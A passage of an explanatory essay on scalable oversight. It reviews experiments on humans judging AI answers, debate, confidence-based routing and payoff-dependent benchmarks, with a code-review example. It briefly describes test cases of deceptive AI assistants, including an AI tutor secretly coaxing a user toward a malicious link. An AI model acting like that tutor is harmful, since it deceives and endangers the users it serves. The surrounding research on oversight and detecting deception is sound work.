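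Deferring to the AI takes no skill, so matching the score it earns is a low bar. The rational benchmark, 0.412 in the example, is much more demanding. Experimenters rarely report it, but readers can sometimes estimate it roughly from the published figures.

### The early experiments

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions on factual knowledge and reading comprehension while chatting with a capable but imperfect language model. People with the model did better than people alone. They also did better than the model alone, and so better than they would have done by always accepting its answers.

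Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggested that part of this success came from many participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. On the factual questions, people who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who ended with a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If close questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations might have led to better answers.

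That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects a mistake in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and a model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers to the model on the other 70% of questions, together they score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. An ideal agent would use the same strategy, but its benefit shrinks as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the pair scores 96.5%, and the gain over always deferring to the model falls from nine points to 1.5.

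The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, which did not appear on the reading questions. People may have sent more messages on hard questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway.

Experiments on debate between 2022 and 2024 gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer questions about a story they could not read in full. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Debate also worked better than consultancy in a 2024 experiment with more persuasive language models, where judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

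In these experiments the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so always deferring to it would have scored only 50%. A real assistant normally gives the answer it rates most likely to be right, an arrangement researchers call open consultancy, and deferring to such an assistant is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than human judges who were simply given a modern model's argument for the answer it had chosen.

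OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that writes critiques of code, did better than individual people. But according to Jain and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT did no better than it did alone.

### A model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew only that the AI was right most of the time.

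In the chat experiment, 192 online workers answered four questions each. They stated a probability for each answer, questioned an older OpenAI model and then revised the probability. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always giving the model's original answer, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). That answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. They also got about 100 of the other 576 wrong, so they lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

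Participants' first guesses could hardly have helped them beat the 75% accuracy of always accepting the AI's answer. If those guesses were independent of the AI's mistakes, the AI would have been right in 71% of disagreements, so an ideal agent who saw only the two answers would have sided with it every time. Any improvement on 75% had to come from the conversations. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant corrected the model. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. The conversations therefore contained some useful information, and the rational benchmark was probably above 75%, though the published figures don't show by how much.

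Participants who had read arguments for both answers scored 73%, about the same as they would have by always deferring to the AI, and those who had not scored 69%. The arguments did not significantly increase the overall gain in accuracy. They helped on the questions the AI had got wrong (p < 0.001), but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Whether the arguments are worth showing depends on how much worse it is to accept an AI's mistake than to reject a correct answer. If it is much worse, better performance on the AI's mistakes could matter more than equal accuracy overall. But by the Brier score, which treats both kinds of error alike, the people who read the arguments did worse (0.376 compared with 0.329, where lower is better). The other group had more confidence in the AI, which was usually right.

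The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and an explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI systems. Half also received AI-written research questions meant to help them check the answer.

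The freelancers with the list of research questions scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. After up to 16 hours of research each, the freelancers scored no better than if they had accepted every answer. The research questions may have been part of the problem, since experts judged only about 40% of them likely to help.

Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. An ideal agent would on average become less confident in wrong answers as it gathered evidence. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Confidence rose even among freelancers who earned a bonus for each correct answer.

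Ten more people answered the questions using the web but no AI. They also averaged 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers with AI help. This is weak evidence because the group was small and not randomly assigned, and those two may have known something about the topics. But scores that high over 48 questions are unlikely to be luck, so a careful researcher could probably answer far more than 75% of the questions correctly. The freelancers did about as well as they would have by deferring to the AI, but well below what they could have scored by making the best use of what was available to them.

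### Sending doubtful cases to people

In confidence-based routing, an organisation keeps the AI's answer when its confidence is high and sends only the remaining cases to people. This helps only if people do better than the AI on those cases.

Jain and colleagues raised the accuracy of an AI fact-checker from 87.7% to 89.3% by replacing its least confident answers with a majority vote of human raters. They sampled 50 answers from the AI for each sentence and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as its confidence. People rated the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which this share was 62% or less. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences, and the human majority vote was right on 71.3%.

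This rule beats both deference and a majority vote of people on every sentence, which scored 80.6%. Its score is also a rough lower limit for the rational benchmark, because an ideal agent who saw the AI's confidence and the human votes could follow the same rule. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same data they scored it on, so the gain is probably a little overstated.

The study then tested nine forms of AI help on the doubtful sentences. Only showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. This evidence raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but lowered it when the AI was wrong. A one-turn debate neither helped nor hurt, possibly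 because people ignored it.

In a larger follow-up, a majority vote of people shown the evidence was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of the rise, because people from earlier rounds could take part. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7% individually, up from 75.1%, and routing the doubtful sentences to them gave a combined accuracy of 90.3%. By then the evidence made no clear difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

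In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing on a wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. About 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them. The researchers excluded one set of questions from the routing tests because the AI's scores on it were almost perfect, and used part of the rest to tune the routing rules. On the remaining 952 questions, the AI scored 68.9%, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small.

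The difference between the two studies lies in the doubtful cases. Jain and colleagues' raters beat the AI by 11 points on the sentences it was unsure about. On the questions that GPT-5-mini was least sure about, it scored 37.7% and unaided individuals scored 28.4%. The questions that were hard for the AI were even harder for people, so sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. (These people were not strictly unaided, because the instructions allowed them to use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.)

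Routing by confidence also fails when an AI's confidence scores are as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones. In the three sets of questions about deception, which are the closest to real oversight, GPT-5-mini's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Adjusting the scores to match the AI's average accuracy cannot fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

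Shi and colleagues found similar difficulties with a larger set of 3,957 questions. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, and for each they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions. Although this choice favours routing, the average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

### An oracle is not an ideal agent

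Both teams also calculated how well someone could do by always knowing whom to believe. Such an oracle gets a question right whenever either the person or the AI does, so its accuracy is

oracle ceiling = P(AI right) + P(person right and AI wrong)

In Xu and colleagues' study, people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so the ceiling on their combined accuracy was about 78%. In Shi and colleagues' study, people were right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions. Claude Sonnet scored 65.3% alone, so the ceiling was 78.0%.

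Better teamwork could not necessarily close the gap between 69% and 78%, because nobody can see in advance which questions make up the 8.9%. Even an ideal agent knows only how often the AI is right given each signal, not whether it is right on a particular question. The code example shows how much difference this makes.

| Policy | Accuracy | Loss per change |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the assistant | 89.0% | 0.49 |
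| Best possible use of the flag and the suspicion | 93.0% | 0.412 |
| Oracle | 97.4% | 0.178 |

(The middle row combines two rules, since the most accurate rule differs from the one with the lowest loss.)

The reviewer is right and the assistant wrong on 84 of every 1,000 changes. In 72 of them, the assistant has flagged a sound change that the reviewer does not suspect. An agent maximising accuracy can get those 72 right by accepting every change with these signals, but must then also accept 32 flawed ones. The other 12 are flawed changes that the reviewer suspects and the assistant passes. Another 162 changes have the same signals but are sound, so the most accurate policy accepts the flawed ones too. Just under half of the oracle's lead in accuracy is achievable, and only a quarter of its lead in loss.

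Xu and colleagues' figures therefore put the rational benchmark between 69% and 78% for an agent choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. If it is near 69%, nobody can do much better without new signals, but if it is nearer 78%, the signals already exist and the routing rules don't use them.

Some of the evidence points to unused signals about whether to believe the person or the AI. Xu and colleagues read the cases where people and the AI disagreed. In one deception set, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing someone to find a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as disguised links. An agent who knew this could decide whom to believe from the type of threat, without using the AI's confidence. But the pattern comes from a small number of cases and needs testing on new ones. Shi and colleagues tried a router that used such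 patterns. It captured more of the people's corrections than a router based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also overrode more of the AI's correct answers.

### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

A person's independent view is especially useful when an AI is unsure, but AI help can weaken it. For the questions an AI was least sure about, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

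That lead is only one question out of 122. By majority vote, the people with help got 47 right and the AI got 46. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on the questions the AI had got right and by five points on the rest, though the five-point rise could be chance. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

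In a different kind of help, the AI split each question into smaller tasks, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to people and combined the results. On the 17 deception questions in the hard set, every final answer was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. The assisting AI split the conversation into ten tasks about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none of them was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

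Shi and colleagues tested revised versions of both methods, using Claude Sonnet to suggest three answers and Google's Gemini to split up the tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with people's answers combined in groups of three.

| | Sonnet, no help | Sonnet's help | Gemini, no help | Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 65.3 | 65.3 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| People | 62.5 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
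| People, where that AI was wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 | 36.2 | 21.8 |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 71.4 |

People with Gemini's help scored about a point higher than they would have by deferring to Gemini. But both kinds of help sharply reduced how often people were right when the AI was wrong, which lowered the maximum accuracy that any later combination of their answers with the AI's could reach. A company might accept that trade-off if it wants a finished decision from each person, but it would do better to leave people unaided if it plans to use them as an independent check on the AI.

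Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. The assistants also had no web search, while the versions they were compared with had it on some factual questions. This might help explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26 points on one of the factual sets.

These averages may understate the harm when the stakes are unequal. When Shi and colleagues had people judge agents' plans, raters caught 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's help. If the code example's payoffs and 10% rate of flaws applied to these plans, that drop would add 0.17 to the average loss per plan. Raters would have to become 19 percentage points more accurate on safe plans to make up for it.

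### Recent tests of debate and document review

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports better results for debate. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic.

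Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. Debate therefore seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with only about 90 people, its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

People would have scored much higher by deferring to an AI. Five commercial models, asked the same questions before any debate, scored between 85% and 93%. The comparison is a little unfair to debate, which researchers developed for situations where nobody can trust an AI's direct answer. Still, people who scored only 58% on questions that ordinary models answer easily could not supervise those models closely.

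Groups were more accurate than individuals. Combining the judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

Judges were also right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion experiments, they were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. These high ratings made up 28% of the total, which implies an accuracy of about 56% for the rest. If both mistakes are equally bad and someone has to choose an answer each time, the confidence ratings have no value, because an ideal agent would still follow the less confident judges, as 56% is better than guessing. The ratings become valuable if the agent can send doubtful cases elsewhere, or if one mistake is much worse than the other.

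AI help has also produced large gains when reviewers must search through documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with American courts on cases in which one side had not responded. Their assistant checked each case against the legal requirements and cited the relevant passages for a human reviewer. On requirements that called for extensive searching, reviewers with the assistant made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time than reviewers without help.

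These gains are for the requirements where the assistant helped most, and a comparison with unaided reviewers cannot show whether the assisted reviewers added anything to the assistant's recommendations. The result still fits Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence helps more than verdicts. A citation can direct a reviewer to a passage they would have missed, and they can check it quickly.

### Which experiments could support a benchmark

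To compute a rational benchmark, an analyst needs each case's first judgement, AI recommendation, final decision and correct answer, preferably with stated probabilities.

Recchia and colleagues collected probabilities before and after the AI help in both experiments. The other teams recorded less precise measures of people's confidence or analysed only their answers. In their main results, all of these studies on question answering and fact-checking weighted every mistake equally.

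| Experiment | What people reported | Access to the data |
|---|---|---|
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Confidence from 0 to 100, before and after | Public, with code |
| Xu and colleagues | Confidence from 0 to 100 | On request, with code |
| Shi and colleagues | Confidence on a five-point scale | Ratings not released |

An analyst could use the public debate data to compute how well an ideal agent could do with a judge's first answer, final answer and confidence. To add deference to the debating model as a benchmark, the analyst would have to ask the model for its own answer to each question. It would be harder to account for the text of the debate, which the judge also saw, because 100 pairs of statements are too few to learn which kinds of argument tend to be true.

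Xu and colleagues' data suit the purpose better. The data include 20 answers from the AI and at least three from people for each question, all with confidence ratings. An analyst could group the questions by task, by the person's and the AI's confidence, and by whether the two agree, then estimate the benchmark with cross-validation. For the 122 hard questions, the analyst could also tell whether people with the AI's suggestions fell short because the suggestions contained too little information or because people used them badly.

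An analyst could even use unequal payoffs for the deception questions, since each is about whether an AI assistant's behaviour is suspicious, and missing a deceptive assistant is usually worse than raising a false alarm. But 202 of the 306 transcripts are deceptive, a far higher share than an overseer would see at work. With the code example's payoffs, an ideal agent would call a transcript suspicious unless the evidence was about 39 times more likely to come from an honest assistant than a deceptive one. The analyst would therefore first have to reweight the transcripts to a realistic rate of deception.

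## What if nobody can state the overseer's payoffs?

The code example assumes that accepting a flawed change is 20 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. The benchmark depends on that ratio, and few organisations could defend such a number for their own work.

Payoffs are hard to state partly because flaws vary in severity. A flaw might misplace a button or expose every customer's password. A reviewer who cannot tell which kind a change might contain should use the average loss, but rare, severe flaws can account for most of that average. Suppose 90% of flaws cause a loss of 2 and 10% cause a loss of 182. The average is 20, of which the severe flaws contribute 18.2. If only 5% of flaws are severe, the average falls to 11.

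Sometimes the reviewer can see what is at stake, such as when a change affects the payment system. A single ratio is then wrong for most changes. If flaws are equally common everywhere, the best rule is to reject only changes that are both flagged and suspicious where a flaw would lose 2, but to reject everything until someone finds better evidence where a flaw would lose 182. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025) mention a medical version of the problem in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, where doctors penalise a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients.

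Payoffs are even harder to state for training labels, because a rater's label has no effect until developers train a model on it, and the effect then depends on the other labels. A hundred random mistakes among 10,000 labels might barely matter, but a hundred mistakes that all favour confident-sounding errors could teach the model to make such errors. A payoff table cannot represent this difference, because it assigns a loss to each decision separately.

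Overseers' own payoffs may also differ from their company's. A reviewer with a deadline may treat a missed flaw as only 10 times as bad as a needless rejection, because rejections delay the release. A reviewer who expects to be blamed for a security breach, but not for a delay, may treat it as 100 times as bad. If the company's ratio is 20, the first reviewer follows the assistant and loses the company an extra 0.078 per change, while the second rejects every change and loses the company an extra 0.488. Both choose optimally by their own payoffs, so an analyst has to state whose payoffs a benchmark uses.

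### How much depends on the ratio

In each of the four situations the code reviewer can face, rejecting is better when the ratio times the number of flawed changes exceeds the number of sound ones. The break-even ratio is therefore the number of sound changes divided by the number of flawed ones, or (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the posterior probability of a flaw.

| What the reviewer sees | Probability of a flaw | Sound ÷ flawed | Reject if the ratio is above |
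|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and suspicion | 73% | 18 ÷ 48 | 0.375 |
| Flag, no suspicion | 31% | 72 ÷ 32 | 2.25 |
| Suspicion, no flag | 6.9% | 162 ÷ 12 | 13.5 |
| Neither | 1.2% | 648 ÷ 8 | 81 |

Between 2.25 and 13.5, the ideal agent rejects every flagged change and accepts every other one, so the reviewer's suspicion never affects the decision. Above 13.5, the agent also rejects a change that the assistant has passed if the reviewer is suspicious of it.

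| Ratio | Best rule with both signals | Loss with the flag alone | Loss with both | What the suspicion adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject only on both | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| 5 | Follow the assistant | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0 |
| 10 | Follow the assistant | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0 |
| 20 | Reject on either | 0.490 | 0.412 | 0.078 |
| 40 | Reject on either | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.318 |
| 100 | Reject everything | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |

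A company that estimated the ratio at 10 would conclude that its reviewers contribute nothing, but at 40 it would find that the same reviewers, reading the same code, cut its losses by more than a third.

### Help that is better at every ratio

Sometimes one form of help is better whatever the payoffs are, so nobody needs to state them. This is Blackwell's comparison of signals, and Guo and colleagues describe a way to test for it. With two states, every payoff table can be built from threshold rules, which Guo and colleagues call V-shaped scoring rules, so checking those rules is enough. For a threshold μ of one half or less, the scores are as follows, where higher is better.

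| Reported probability of a flaw | Score if flawed | Score if sound |
|---|---|---|
| μ or below | 0 | 1/2 + μ/(2(1 − μ)) |
| Above μ | 1 | 1/2 − μ/(2(1 − μ)) |

A report on the wrong side of the threshold loses 1 point if the change is flawed and μ/(1 − μ) if it is sound. At μ = 1/21 these losses are in the ratio 20 to 1, as in the code example. (The name comes from the graph of the best expected score against the reviewer's belief, which has its lowest point at μ. For thresholds above one half, the two states swap roles.)

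The analyst computes the ideal agent's expected score with each form of help at every threshold on a grid. If one form does at least as well at every threshold, it is more informative in Blackwell's sense, and no ideal agent would do better with the other.

Guo and colleagues tried this on five image models that predict heart problems from chest X-rays, with thresholds 0.01 apart. They measured how much each model added to decisions extracted from radiologists' written reports. Under the quadratic score, every model added at least 20% of the total available information value. VisionTransformer added the most at every threshold, and Inception v3 added the least. A hospital could therefore prefer VisionTransformer without deciding how bad a missed diagnosis is.

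This grid is too coarse to show much about rare disasters, because every ratio above 99 corresponds to a threshold between 0 and 0.01. An analyst studying dangerous failures should space the grid evenly in ratios instead.

The comparison must also include what the overseer already knows. Used alone, the vendor's second code assistant is more informative than the first at every ratio, but at a ratio of 20 the first helps the reviewer more.

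Often, neither of two assistants is better for every overseer. Suppose a more cautious assistant catches 95 of the 100 flaws but also flags 270 sound changes. An ideal agent who sees only one assistant's flags would prefer the original when the ratio is between about 1.1 and 12, and the cautious one when it is between 12 and 126.

For such cases, Guo and colleagues propose, in their work on explanations, a worst-case value:

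robust value = min over μ of [ideal agent's score with the signal − ideal agent's score without it]

Taking a signal's minimum value over every threshold from 0 to 1 makes the measure too strict to be useful. At a threshold of 0, false alarms do no harm, so the agent can reject everything and no information has any value. The minimum is therefore zero for every signal. The measure becomes informative only when someone rules out implausible thresholds, which still requires a judgement about payoffs, though a much looser one.

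Even a complete ordering is proved only for ideal agents. In the house-price experiment, people who saw no highlights improved no more with the AI that had more to add than with the other AI. To find out whether an ordering holds for real overseers, researchers would have to assign the forms of help at random and compare the overseers' decisions across the same thresholds.

### Reporting results over a range

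Without an ordering, an analyst can show how the result changes with the ratio. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a popular method of this kind, decision-curve analysis, in 2006 to compare medical tests and prediction models. For each threshold *t*, the analyst computes

net benefit = share of cases correctly acted on − share needlessly acted on × *t*/(1 − *t*)

In code review, acting means rejecting a change. The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) is one divided by the ratio, so it converts needless rejections into an equivalent number of missed flaws. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 changes. Catching every flaw with no needless rejections would score 100, and accepting every change would score 0.

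| Rule | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject only on both | 44 | 46 | 47 | 48 |
| Follow the assistant | 62 | 71 | 76 | 78 |
| Reject on either | 42 | 67 | 79 | 87 |
| Reject everything | −80 | 10 | 55 | 82 |

Following the assistant is best at ratios of 5 and 10, and rejecting on either signal is best at 20 and 50. The two rules do equally well at 13.5. Managers who would never agree on an exact ratio only have to decide whether a missed flaw is more or less than 13.5 times as bad as a needless rejection. If they cannot decide that, the evidence does not favour either rule.

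The crossing point is an estimate that depends on how many flawed changes the reviewer suspects and the assistant passes. That count is 12 here, but it could easily be 7 or 20 in another sample of 1,000 changes. A 95% interval for the crossing point would run from roughly 8 to 26, so an analyst should check whether the curves cross in about the same place on new cases.

An analyst can apply a new threshold to a prediction model's probabilities, but a reviewer who accepts or rejects has already applied one. Rescoring those decisions at another ratio shows how the same decisions would score, but not how well the reviewer could decide at that ratio. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting reviewers' probabilities under a proper scoring rule. They could also tell one random group of reviewers that the ratio is 5 and another that it is 20. If the second group doesn't reject more of the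 suspicious changes that the assistant passes, the curves overstate what reviewers would achieve in practice.

### Asking the people responsible

The most direct remedy is to ask whoever is responsible for the consequences. Hullman and colleagues suggest an exploratory study to learn which payoffs apply in a setting, followed by an experiment that gives those payoffs to new participants. They cite Fernandes and colleagues' study of public-transport decisions as an example.

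*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows that when a judge chooses between two verdicts, the four payoffs affect the decision only through one ratio, so the people responsible don't have to fill in the whole payoff table. To calculate the ratio, the analyst subtracts the wrong decision's payoff from the right one's in each state, then divides one difference by the other. In the flight-booking example, the right choice is worth 1.80 dollars more than the wrong one if the flight is late and 1 dollar more if it is punctual, so the ratio is 1.8.

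An interviewer can get this ratio by asking how many sound changes the company would reject to stop one serious flaw, or by asking how likely a flaw must be before the company should reject a change. Someone who answers 20 to the first question should answer about 5% to the second. If they answer 20% instead, which implies a ratio of only 4, they have not yet settled what they want, and a benchmark built on either answer doesn't deserve much confidence.

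The interviewer can also describe a real past change that was suspicious but not flagged, with a 6.9% chance of a flaw, and ask what the reviewer should have done. This is a better test than an abstract question because that 6.9% falls between the disputed ratios. If a security officer and a product manager still disagree, averaging their answers would produce a ratio that neither accepts. Reporting the result under each person's ratio shows whether their disagreement affects the conclusion.

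### Inferring payoffs from past choices

An organisation might instead look at what its overseers have done. If a reviewer rejects whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds some level, that level reveals the ratio. However, choices depend on beliefs as well as payoffs. For a reviewer who believes that a fraction μ of all changes are flawed, the best policy is to reject when

P(signals | flawed) / P(signals | sound) ≥ (1 / ratio) × (1 − μ) / μ

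Many combinations of ratio and belief can therefore lead to the same decision. A reviewer who always follows the assistant may know that 10% of changes are flawed and have a ratio anywhere between 2.25 and 13.5. Another may have a ratio of 20 but wrongly believe that 3% of changes are flawed. Both would make the same decisions, although only the second is mistaken. *Revealed Information* (2024) develops a method to find every combination of payoffs and prior beliefs that fits a judge's bail decisions. Asking reviewers to estimate the base rate would narrow the possibilities.

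Economists have studied bail closely because judges must predict what defendants will do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges' decisions with those of an algorithm and estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. A comparison like this doesn't require weighing crime against detention, because one improves while the other stays the same. Similarly, the code assistant beats the unaided reviewer however the two kinds of mistake are weighted, because it makes fewer of both.

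But the judges may have had other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues stress the need to specify which payoffs an analysis covers. *Man and machine* (2026) points out that the law required the judges in their data to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which makes other aims less of a problem than in most settings. Code reviewers, for example, rarely work under a law that limits what they may consider.

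Rambachan (2022) argues in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that the comparison also relies on stronger assumptions. Because it pools the judges, it can reveal mistakes only if all the judges have the same payoffs and the same kind of private information, and if those payoffs don't vary with the defendant's characteristics.

Rambachan examines each judge separately and lets payoffs and private information vary. He first proves that mistakes are impossible to detect if every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's payoffs, because some set of payoffs will then explain any pattern of decisions. The same is true if the analyst knows nothing about what jailed defendants would have done if released.

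To make the question testable, the analyst must assume that some characteristics affect only the judge's beliefs about risk. For example, a defendant's record of missing court might change how likely the judge thinks another absence is, but not how bad that absence would be. The analyst also needs limits on the unobserved outcomes, which Rambachan gets from the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. He then looks for misrankings, in which a judge releases one group of defendants but detains a less risky group that matches it on every characteristic that may affect payoffs.

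The reviewer who sees the flags but acts only on suspicion makes this kind of mistake. This reviewer accepts changes that are flagged but seem fine, although 31% of them are flawed, and rejects changes that are unflagged but seem suspicious, although only 6.9% of them are flawed. The acceptances make sense only if the ratio is below 2.25, and the rejections only if it is above 13.5. No ratio fits both, so the analyst can call the decisions mistaken without knowing the reviewer's payoffs. This assumes that a flag doesn't indicate how bad a flaw would be. If the assistant flagged mostly trivial flaws, accepting those changes might be reasonable.

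In New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, Rambachan found that at least 20% of the judges he studied misranked defendants. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, and the judges responded too little to the difference between these two groups. The remaining judges may also have made mistakes, because the test detects only mistakes that no permitted payoffs could explain.

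Payoffs still matter when deciding what to do about the mistakes. Rambachan measured social welfare as a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, and estimated it in the worst case consistent with the data. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made detectable mistakes never lowered this measure and raised it by up to 20%. Letting the algorithm make all of those judges' decisions lowered it by up to 25% under some weights.

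When an overseer acts on information missing from the data, an analyst can mistake it for an unusual payoff. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes judges' written reasons for decisions that did not fit the researchers' models. The cases involved errors in the court forms, out-of-county offences missing from the database, or details that came up only at the hearing. In one case, the judge knew that another jurisdiction already had the defendant in custody. If code reviewers gave a one-line reason whenever they departed from the inferred rule, an analyst could see whether they had different aims or better information.

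A deeper objection is that people's choices may not express their aims at all. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) warn that people click mindlessly, and that a radiologist's diagnosis in the moment can differ from their considered judgement. A code reviewer who accepts everything behaves as if a missed flaw were less than 0.375 times as bad as a needless rejection, but it is far more likely that the reviewer has stopped reading. A benchmark that used this ratio would count inattention as perfect judgement. Before using an inferred ratio, an organisation should check that the ratio predicts decisions on new cases with different stakes, and that the overseers accept it when shown it.

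### Review time as a budget

An overseer's time is also part of the payoffs, because an hour spent reviewing one code change can't be spent on others. Given unlimited time, a team of experts could probably understand almost any single change, but AI systems produce so many that each gets only a few minutes. Scalable oversight then means improving the quality of judgement per hour of human attention.

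How to allocate review hours depends on the stakes. The table shows how much the expected loss falls when a reviewer who already has the assistant's flag also reads one change and forms a suspicion.

| Ratio | Reading a flagged change | Reading an unflagged change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.094 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.383 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When missed flaws are nearly harmless, the reviewer should read flagged changes to find sound ones that the assistant wrongly flagged. When the penalty for a missed flaw is 20 or 40, the reviewer should read unflagged changes to find flaws the assistant missed. When the penalty is 100, a quick reading is worthless because it can never show that a change is safe enough to accept, so those changes need a slower and more reliable review.

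A time budget can also reverse the conclusion about whether a form of help is useful. Suppose reading a change takes six minutes and the team has 40 hours. At a ratio of 20, it can read 400 unflagged changes and reduce the total loss by about 38. Now suppose an AI-written summary halves the reading time but makes reviewers slightly less perceptive, so each reading reduces the loss by only 0.07. The team can then read 800 changes and reduce the total loss by 56. A study that gave every participant the same changes and ignored reading time would find that the summary harms judgement.

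Delay matters separately from the total number of hours. An agent that needs approval may sit idle until a reviewer responds, so a slow review can hold up work even when the reviewer accepts the change.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide scarce human labels among many tasks. In their setting, a company uses AI to predict many averages, such as customers' mean answers to survey questions, and pays people for some real answers to correct the predictions. They call a task difficult if people's answers still vary widely after the company has made the best use of the AI's predictions. If task *q* has importance *w*, difficulty *A* and a price per label of *c*, the best number of labels is proportional to

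√(*w* × *A* / *c*)

The square root appears because the error on a task is *A* divided by the number of labels, so each extra label helps less than the last. It also makes the rule less sensitive to mistakes about importance. If a company overstates one task's importance by a factor of four relative to the others, the ratio of that task's labels to theirs will be only about twice what it should be.

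Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates them as the labels arrive and assigns each new label where it is likely to help most. In a simulation with 2,000 labels, the weighted error it aims to minimise was 3.4% above the best possible, compared with 36.4% when the labels were divided equally. The gain was much smaller on a real survey with 68 questions. Although the hardest question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest, the method needed at most 4.5% fewer labels to match the accuracy of an equal division. Gains were larger, up to 40% less error, when the researchers made importance, price and difficulty vary together.

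This method would suit a team that wants to know how often its assistant errs on each type of code. Estimating an average is a different problem from finding one dangerous change, so the method doesn't identify which individual changes to inspect.

### Should an experiment fix the payoffs?

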